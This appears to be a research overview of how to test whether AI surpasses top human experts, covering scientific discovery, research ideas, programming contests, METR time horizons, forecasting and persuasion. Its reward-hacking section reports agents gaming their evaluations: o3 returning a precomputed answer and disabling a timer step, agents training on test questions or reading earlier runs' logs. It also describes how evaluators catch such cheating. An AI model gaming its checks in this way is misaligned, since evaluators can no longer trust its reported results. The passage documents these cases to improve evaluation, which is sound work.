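Zahavy thinks a modern model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not have arrived at the assumptions themselves, because there was too little data for induction and deduction cannot supply its own premises. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) makes a similar argument about Max Planck, who in 1900 assumed that energy is exchanged in discrete amounts, an idea with no place in classical physics. Physicists can adjust a theory to fit a small discrepancy, but an unlimited contradiction forces them to adopt new axioms.

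These describe well what a model would have to do, but they are weaker as proof that it can't. Inventing a strange new code for the Unique Games proof seems closer to abduction than to routine deduction. Still, a proof checker could confirm that the code worked, while Einstein waited years for the eclipse measurements that supported his theory.

#### Why the test is hard to run

Today's leading models cannot take the test because their training data contains the answer. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how hard the answer is to disguise. A small open-weight model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted the evidence, in three cases from the history of science and two invented ones. It was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, about the same as guessing, when the names were replaced. Even then, it got relativity right every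 time, apparently because it recognised the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which appears throughout the theory.

A fair test therefore needs a model trained only on old text, but later knowledge easily gets into the training data. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or a modern editor may have added footnotes. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1931, but Zhang reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. A model should assign lower probability to descriptions of events after its cutoff, and historical models generally do. The paper states that this is not enough to rule out leaks, so it also tests whether the models can recall each event.

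Clean models are also weak, because there is much less old text to train on. Levine's model, talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens, or pieces of words, while leading modern models learn from many trillions. *Introducing talkie* calls it the largest model of its kind that its makers knew of, and they were planning a successor at the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. If a model like that failed to find general relativity, the failure would be very weak evidence about what the systems that solve famous open problems can do.

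The people who run the test can also give too much away. In an online discussion, the writer Gwern suggests that old documents may have survived, and later been scanned, because they turned out to be on the right track. Hints are a more obvious problem. A researcher who shows a model the most revealing experiments has already decided for it which oddities deserve an explanation, and that is one of the hardest choices.

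#### Attempts so far

The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a small model called Machina Mirabilis, with about 3.3 billion adjustable parameters, on text from before 1900. The standard version's training data included some later material, so Hla also built a stricter version, described in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*. Another version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that 19th-century physics could not explain.

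Hla gave the model experimental findings such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a person in an elevator that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. According to Zhang, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but did not develop it. Mostly the model failed, imitating the language of old physics books without understanding how the phenomena were related.

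Even a strong model's failure would prove little, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. Success would be much more informative, but it would only show that the model could match Einstein on a problem someone else had chosen as important.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests creating artificial worlds with hidden laws instead. No model can have read about these laws, and researchers can make as many worlds as they like. If AI systems found simple theories there but not in the real world, physics itself might be part of the obstacle, because the remaining theories could be too complex or impossible to test.

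The British research funding agency ARIA (2026) has built a benchmark in which models experiment on a simulated world to discover its rules. Some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting. The benchmark counts only the best of each model's three runs per world, so it does not measure reliability.

In a simpler setting, Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model data from many simulated solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different wrong law of gravity for each system instead of a single law. The result is a warning that good predictions need not come from a good theory. It doesn't measure what the best AI systems can do, because this model was specialised for orbits.

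AI is also contributing to new physics. Pagel reports that on 25 November the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate quantum theory of gravity, developed over months of close work with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists have been trying for a century to reconcile quantum theory with general relativity. It is much too early to know whether the theory describes nature, and GPT-6 Astra did not develop it alone.

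### Research ideas judged blind

Studies of research ideas compare AI with people more directly. In an experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, more than 100 researchers in language technology wrote or reviewed ideas. An AI system generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), reviewers who did not know which ideas came from AI rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the human ones, 5.64 to 4.84 out of 10.

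*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether the ideas worked by randomly assigning 43 researchers to carry out either a human idea or an AI one. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote short papers, which 58 experts reviewed blind.

| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
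| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure. Their final scores were also lower, but with only 43 projects the differences could be due to chance. The teams carrying out AI ideas spent fewer hours on them (94 versus 113), though they reported being more familiar with the topic. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the scores are little evidence about current systems. The more lasting finding is that experts who read only a proposal overrated the AI's ideas, which is a reason to distrust any study that stops at the proposal stage.

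More recent studies compare AI proposals with what people went on to publish. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents produce more than 90,000 proposals from earlier research, then checked how often they matched the ideas in papers from 2026. The agents fell well short of the human research community, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals didn't close the gap. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) scored AI ideas against checklists drawn from real papers. The best idea for each paper met 42% of the items about the broad problem, but only 16% of those about the gap in existing research and 12% of those about the method.

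Similarity to human ideas is an odd measure of taste, because a system with better taste than the human community would also score poorly. *IdeaTaste* partly addresses this objection with a blind review. Experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, especially on likelihood of success, and gave the lowest ratings to ideas that appeared in no human paper. This suggests that the unusual ideas were mostly weak, rather than good ideas that people had overlooked.

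The comparison is still biased towards people, because the human ideas came from finished papers, a filter the AI proposals had not gone through. The reviewers also judged the AI ideas without anyone having carried them out. Even so, the best current evidence is that AI is worse than researchers at turning a promising topic into a specific project, at least in AI research.

### What would show superiority

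*rTaste* (2026) has a better design for testing judgement. AI agents read a recent paper, propose five cheap experiments and predict the results, and then every experiment is run. This makes it possible to judge proposals by their results instead of by how persuasive they sound or how closely they resemble what people did.

A convincing comparison with the best humans would apply the same approach to larger questions:

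1. Leading researchers and an AI system each submit the same number of questions in one field, with equal time, tools and research budgets, and predict the answers.
2. Organisers rewrite all the questions in one style and assign them at random to teams that don't know who proposed them.
3. The teams investigate every question, including those that look unpromising.
4. Blind judges rate the results when the work is finished, and again several years later, when they can see what other researchers have built on.

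The AI system would be better at choosing questions if its best few questions led to more important work than the best few from any of the researchers, and if the result held in other fields. Averages matter less, since one great question can be worth more than a hundred sound ones. The test would take a lot of expert work. The 43 small projects in Si and colleagues' study took about 4,400 hours of it and still did not establish which group's ideas were better.

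A quicker version may be possible in mathematics, because AI can now answer many questions in hours and the same solver could work on both sides' questions. Judges could then check whether the answers made other problems easier. For new concepts, they could measure part of this by counting. A valuable definition should appear in later proofs and shorten them, and Lean records which definitions each proof depends on. Once Alpöge's new definition is public, other mathematicians can check whether it does this for problems he had not already solved.

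## Engineering and optimisation tasks with no maximum score

A computer can judge a delivery schedule in seconds, whereas the value of a research question may take years to emerge. Suppose a company has to send 40 vans to 2,000 addresses. A simple program can add up the distance for any schedule, and a schedule of 9,000 km is better than one of 9,400 km. But nobody can check every schedule to find the shortest, because even one van can make 20 stops in about 2.4 quintillion different orders.

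In many engineering tasks, an AI system has to produce the best program, schedule or algorithm it can. A computer scores the result, and no known answer sets a maximum score. Instead of an answer key, people supply a mark to beat, such as the best schedule a human planner has found. Two systems that both beat the mark can still get different scores, so the test remains useful above human level.

A shortest possible schedule exists, but nobody knows its length, so winning margins are hard to interpret. If it is 8,950 km long, a planner who cuts a schedule from 9,400 km to 9,000 km has already made most of the possible improvement. The next 20 km might be harder to save than the first 400.

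### Contests against the best programmers

AtCoder, a Japanese company that runs programming contests, invites 12 of the world's best competitors to each of its annual finals in Tokyo. The heuristic final has a single open-ended problem like the one about the vans, while the algorithm final has several problems with exact solutions. OpenAI sponsors the event and has entered its own systems.

In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won AtCoder's heuristic final with about 1.81 trillion points, and OpenAI's model came second with 1.65 trillion. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* puts the margin at about 9.5%. The model worked for ten hours without human help, under the same rules as the finalists, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. AtCoder's administrator, Yoichi Iwata,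 thought the model was excellent at raw optimisation but still worse than people at inventing creative methods (Particle.news' *Human Programmer Edges Out OpenAI Model by 9.5% in AtCoder Finals*).

OpenAI did better that year at the ICPC World Finals, the leading contest for university teams. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an experimental model solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. The best human team solved 11. ICPC problems have right and wrong answers, so the maximum score is 12, and the contest could not show how much further ahead the system might have been.

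The 2026 AtCoder finals were much more one-sided. OpenAI's system won even though the organisers chose a heuristic problem designed to suit people, as Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. An estimate in days is easier to understand than a margin in points.

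The next day, OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm final, including two that no human finalist solved. It scored 8,300 points, and the best person scored 4,300. One problem took it about three hours and several failed attempts. The Decoder describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness and no internet access. Borys Minaiev, who works on such models at OpenAI, said the system could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

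These are strong results because the opponents were among the best in the world and both sides had the same problems and deadline. The two sides were less equal in computing power and in how many ideas they could try. The official rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* let contestants submit as often as they liked, at least five minutes apart. But a person can develop only a few ideas at once, while a harness can run many copies of a model in parallel. Submissions also closed overnight, and only the human contestants needed that time to sleep.

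The Japanese company Sakana AI has reported a similar win by its ALE-Agent, which uses several leading models. The agent beat all 804 human participants in an ordinary AtCoder heuristic contest, using $1,300 of computing power (Sakana AI). That is a lot to spend on a programming contest, but very little for a company planning routes for delivery vans that drive thousands of kilometres a day.

### Benchmarks with a human mark to beat

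A contest happens only once, so researchers have also built benchmarks they can run on each new model. ALE-Bench uses problems from AtCoder's past heuristic contests, so researchers can compare a model's score with those of the original contestants. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* introduced the benchmark together with ALE-Agent, which had placed 21st in a live contest with 1,000 human participants in May 2025. ALE-Agent's later first place therefore shows considerable progress, although the problems and opponents were different.

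AlgoTune measures how much a model can speed up a working numerical program, such as one that solves a system of equations, while still giving equally good answers. The baseline is code built on standard software libraries. Ori Press and colleagues, who released the benchmark in 2025, found that their best agent made the programs 1.72 times as fast on average. It mostly made surface changes, such as switching to a faster library, and seldom found a better algorithm.

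PostTrainBench is closer to AI research. An agent receives a small language model that can continue a text but has not been trained to follow instructions. It has ten hours on a single graphics processor to make the model score as high as possible on a given test. When the benchmark came out in early 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the finished versions that the models' developers had released. The developers had far more computing power and time, but they were building general assistants rather than preparing for one test. On one test of using software tools, an agent's version of a small Google model scored 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%.

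| Task | Human mark | AI result |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | Best of 12 finalists | First place |
| ALE-Agent's winning contest | Best of 804 participants | First place |
| AlgoTune | Standard library code | 1.72 times as fast (2025) |
| PostTrainBench | 51.1% | 23.2% (early 2026) |
| Multiplying 4-by-4 matrices (AlphaEvolve) | 49 multiplications | 48 (2025) |

The AlgoTune and PostTrainBench results come from older models, so they are probably well below what the best current systems could score. Epoch AI points out that there is no reason to treat such a benchmark as finished when a model matches the human score.

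The marks also represent very different amounts of human work. AtCoder's finalists had hours or days, while hundreds of engineers may have improved a software library over decades. Epoch AI suggests a particularly demanding test of this second kind, in which an AI system writes a compiler for the C programming language that works as well and as efficiently as those in common use. A compiler translates a program into instructions a processor can carry out. To succeed, the system would have to match the accumulated work of a profession, which is much harder than beating one person in a timed contest.

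### How AlphaEvolve found a shorter calculation

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to improve programs that a computer can score. Its best-known discovery concerns matrices, grids of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics, engineering and AI.

The usual method for multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices requires eight multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years nobody found a method with fewer that worked for all ordinary numbers and could also be applied to blocks. AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48, in these steps:

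1. The researchers restated the task as a search. Every method of this kind corresponds to a way of breaking up a certain three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, and each piece costs one multiplication. The aim was to find fewer pieces.
2. They supplied a standard program that starts with random pieces and gradually adjusts them until they add up to the table. They also supplied a scoring program that runs the search several times and records the smallest number of pieces that works.
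3. Google's Gemini models read the search program, along with earlier versions and their scores, and proposed changes to its code. Some of the useful changes added random noise, and others pushed the numbers towards exact values.
4. The scoring program tested each new version. AlphaEvolve kept a varied collection of promising versions and used them as starting points for further changes.
5. One of the improved programs found a solution with 48 pieces. The researchers could then confirm that the pieces added up to the table exactly.

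The language models improved the program that searched for the new multiplication method, rather than writing the method themselves. They needed only a score showing whether each change had helped, so nobody had to know beforehand that a method with 48 multiplications was possible.

Saving one multiplication in 49 matters more for large matrices, because the method can be applied to blocks within blocks. Five levels of blocks are enough for a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, and (48/49)^5 is about 0.90, so the new method needs about 10% fewer multiplications. In practice, extra additions and the time spent moving data can cancel out the saving.

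Google also uses some of what AlphaEvolve has produced. Genewein and colleagues mention its improvements to chip circuits in production. Google DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. When the researchers tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. This suggests that human records in such problems are often good but not the best possible.

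### How METR measures longer tasks

Results measured in points, kilometres and multiplications can't be added together to show how AI is progressing across different tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. It defines a model's "time horizon" as the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. It averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. One way to write the curve is:

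**P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)**

- P is the agent's chance of success.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the agent's time horizon.
- b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

When t equals h, P is one half. If an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and b is 1, its chance of success is 80% on a 10-hour task and 33% on an 80-hour one. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to be limited to tasks that take a person no more than about 24 minutes.

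METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

In 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months over six years. The newest figures come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The horizon would grow about 3.3-fold in a year at the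 old rate and about tenfold at the new one.

The trend is more reliable than any single figure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Understanding AI points out that the resulting range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks.

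*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. The horizons, however, could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A straight line on METR's chart therefore does not mean that each doubling was an equal advance. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

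### Raising the score without doing the job

Any automatic score can be raised without doing the intended work, which AI researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to make a sorting program faster might store the right answers for the test lists, or change the clock that times the program. The score would go up, but the program would not sort new lists any faster.

In 2025 METR caught OpenAI's o3 model cheating on a task to speed up some code for a graphics processor. In one run, the model found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and switched off a step that the timer needed to measure the work properly. Agents on PostTrainBench sometimes trained their model on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training one.

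Cheating can change a result completely. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists three time horizons that METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026:

| Treatment of runs in which the model cheated | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of the three measurements robust. The first may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. The second may be too high if the model tended to cheat on tasks it could not otherwise do.

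Evaluators can make cheating harder by hiding some tests. AtCoder ranks contestants provisionally during the contest, then determines the final ranking by running each contestant's last program on new inputs, so a program that happens to suit the provisional inputs gains no lasting advantage. Evaluators can also run the scoring program on a separate computer that the agent cannot reach.

Evaluators also read what the agent did. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, then several people review them and correct the scores. This works well for blatant cases like a tampered clock. Unexpected shortcuts that the instructions did not rule out are harder to judge, because finding such shortcuts is also what makes AlphaEvolve useful. Reviewers can also miss a trick that no one has thought to look for.

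### Research work inside AI companies

OpenAI's researchers now give much of their own work to AI agents, and nobody designed that work as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents succeed without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results by how long the work would take a person:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
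|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends even more on the kind of work than on its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve watching a model's training for problems. They succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users.

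The mix of tasks has changed since March, so some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning what to delegate. OpenAI's previous report, from September, also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In that report, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours (The Rundown AI).

These success rates are much lower than METR's time horizon would suggest. Fitting METR's curve to the two October figures, with three hours and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes. A working week is about 17 times as long. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% reliability and finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

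Part of this gap comes from differences in how human working time is measured. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the setting well. A change that takes one of those researchers three hours could take a new contractor several days. Some tasks that researchers delegate may also be impossible or badly explained, which is much less likely in a benchmark checked by its designers.

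But units probably don't explain the whole gap. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate drops substantially when the evaluation covers overall quality and not only what a program can check. Code can pass every test and still be too confusing to maintain.

A precise score lets an AI system try thousands of ideas and keep the best, but the task must also be self-contained enough for the score to capture most of what matters. Agents usually fail to write inference code, even though a computer can easily measure how fast it runs. Such code, unlike a contest program, has to fit into a large existing system. Agents can usually watch over a training run, although this requires some judgement.

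AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard for outsiders to assess. AI agents are also expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days.

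Models still do much worse when they have to decide what good work would look like. In one such task from METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them clearly useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). OpenAI's researchers also complained about their agents' research judgement. They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher told the company they had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last.

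## Forecasting, persuasion and practical work

Most paid work gives slower and less reliable feedback than a programming contest. A forecaster may wait months to see what happens, and a shopkeeper can make good decisions all month and still lose money. Other people also react, as when customers haggle or listeners argue back. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests.

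### How many questions a forecasting contest needs

A forecaster's Brier score over several questions is the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, and only the first two happen. The squared gaps are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, so the score is 0.07. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, which is worse.

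Luck makes small differences in skill very hard to see. When events have a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% leads a second one who says 60% by only 0.01 on average. The better forecaster is ahead by 0.07 when an event happens and behind by 0.13 when it doesn't, so the worse one wins 30% of the questions. A standard formula estimates how many questions give an 80% chance of confirming a real lead, by the usual 95% standard:

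**questions needed ≈ (2.8 × spread / lead)²**

The spread is the standard deviation of the lead across questions. Here it is about 0.092, so the contest needs about 660 questions. If the second forecaster said 65% instead of 60%, the contest would need about 2,600. Real contests need even more, because several questions may depend on the same election or war.

### Level with superforecasters on ForecastBench

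The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, and the other half from "market questions", taken from prediction platforms.

The AI systems quickly narrowed the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the superforecasters' lead at 0.017, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would match them in November 2026.

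They seem to have done so a few months early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* no longer found a statistically significant difference in accuracy between several AI systems and superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. In April the best AI had been well behind on those questions, with a Brier score of roughly 0.059 against 0.039.

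The superforecasters' scores in this comparison date from 2024, when they last answered questions for ForecastBench, and the AI systems have since answered different ones. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but says this extrapolation grows less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the outcome, raises further objections in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. It says the superforecasters worked alone and under severe time pressure, with about eight people on each question. The company normally uses at least 16, who can discuss the question and update their forecasts. Some models also copied market forecasts. When the organisers showed GPT-4.5 the current market forecasts, it submitted the exact market figure for 26 of 122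 questions. Copying a good market produces a good score without demonstrating forecasting skill.

After the July result, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, only require looking up sports records. These complaints about the benchmark's coverage are reasonable. The one about teamwork matters most here because it suggests the human score was well below the best people can do.

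### The same questions at the same time

Metaculus runs a fairer comparison. Ten professional forecasters, known as Pros, answer the same questions as AI forecasting programs, or bots, during the same months, and the bots cannot see the Pros' answers. The organisers combine the ten Pros into one team and ten bots into another. They choose the bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so a bot cannot get onto the team through luck on the questions used to compare the teams.

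The results up to December come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero would mean the teams were equally accurate, and a positive score would mean the bots were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Were the Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
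| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The teams shared 99 questions in spring, and the 95% confidence interval for the gap between them ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been slightly better than the Pros or moderately worse. That interval implies that the gap on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, confirming a true average gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions. At three seasons a year with 99 shared questions each, this would take more than five years, and developers would replace the bots many times in that period. Confirming the summer gap of 0.26 points would take at least 38,000 questions.

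Individual scores still favour people. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. But the top score in a long list reflects luck as well as skill. In spring the best Pro averaged 25.3 points and the best bot 20.5, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. The evidence does not show that any bot is better than the best human, and only weakly suggests that the best human is still ahead.

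A bot called laertes led the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, on 20 August 2026 with about 661 points. The best human had 621, and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* but compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. He works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so this caution goes against his own interest.

The best bots would probably beat every human if both sides had only one hour per question. De Neufville says a model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In one case, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board. Nobody seems to have run a contest with this time limit, though it would be cheap.

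#### General models and forecasting systems

The top entrants are mostly harnesses that forecasting companies or hobbyists have built around general models. The bot that won in spring ran several kinds of news and web research in parallel, then combined several forecasts. Metaculus also entered dozens of general models with one shared prompt and a simple news search, and only one, GPT-5.1, reached the top 20. The blogger Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

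Success on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to the conditional ones that decision-makers care about most, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because the world follows only one of the possible paths. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there hundreds of times, which shows how likely each outcome was. This removes most of the luck that makes real contests slow, though the game is much simpler than a real country.

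Forecasters have been oddly weak at predicting AI progress itself. In early summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

### Hurricanes

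Weather suits a specialised model much better than politics does, because decades of measurements provide training data and every forecast can be checked within days. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which learned from such records, cannot forecast an election, and a general language model could not replace it. *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that the model can give an extra day of warning, but this is in comparison with earlier models, not with people.

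The model has been compared with forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, who are among the best in the world. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports results up to 6 September 2026 for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. The model predicted where storms would go more accurately than the center's official forecasts did, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It had also beaten them at most forecast ranges in 2025. The two were about equal at predicting how strong storms would be.

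*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) says the center's forecasters began using Google DeepMind's model in their official forecasts in 2025. They could have matched its score by copying its predicted track, so their own adjustments made their tracks less accurate on average. Some of those adjustments were deliberate. Lowry explains that computer models can shift sharply every six or twelve hours, and that the center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady because officials have to plan evacuations around them. With Hurricane Lowell, the AI model had much smaller errors than the center, but its forecasts jumped around at first.

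This is good evidence that the model is superhuman at predicting a storm's track several days ahead, but not that it would be better at advising a governor.

A season also contains fewer independent trials than it seems to. A single storm may produce dozens of forecasts, but errors often carry over from one day to the next, so it is safer to count storms. If the model's typical lead were half as large as the spread between storms, about 31 storms would be enough to confirm it. Three ocean basins can produce that many in a busy year, so a year or two of hurricane forecasts can provide stronger evidence than several seasons of political forecasts.

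### How the forecasting prediction has fared

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI might match trained people at geopolitical forecasting but would not meaningfully outperform them. This has held so far, and the newest tournament's results fit it almost exactly. The hurricane results don't count against the prediction because they concern weather.

The prediction has not had a strict test. The Metaculus questions mix geopolitics with business, sport and science. The organisers also combined the Pros' separate answers by formula, whereas a trained team would discuss them. Some top human forecasters now use AI to find information, which goes beyond the "simple automated tools" that people may use under the prediction's terms.

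The trend is a reason for doubt. The bot team went from 20 points behind to roughly level between mid-2025 and spring 2026. If trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, the bots should now stay roughly level with them; otherwise the bots should move clearly ahead. The small change between spring and summer fits both possibilities.

### Persuasion against paid and expert opponents

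In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,242 people took an online quiz for money. Many chatted with a persuader, either a person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while taking the quiz. The persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and a wrong answer to others, and human persuaders earned a bonus for success. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for human persuaders.

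The gap was widest when persuaders argued for wrong answers, with Claude succeeding about 46% of the time and people about 35%. This part of the experiment is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since anyone who accepted a wrong answer lost money. But the loss was tiny, and people have little reason to resist persuasion on a trivia question. The human persuaders were also ordinary online recruits with a financial incentive, not trained salespeople or negotiators.

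Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues showed political messages to 4,955 Americans and found that GPT-4's messages rivalled those of professional persuasion experts, and did better on some issues. Each participant only read a short text, so the experts could not use their skill at listening and replying. The experiment also measured what people said they believed, which is much easier to change than what they do.

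A larger study by Hackenburg and others in 2025 involved almost 77,000 people in Britain and 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it as much as 51% more persuasive, which shows that ordinary chatbots of that time were less persuasive than they could have been. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The study compared models with one another, so it does not show how they would do against the best human persuaders.

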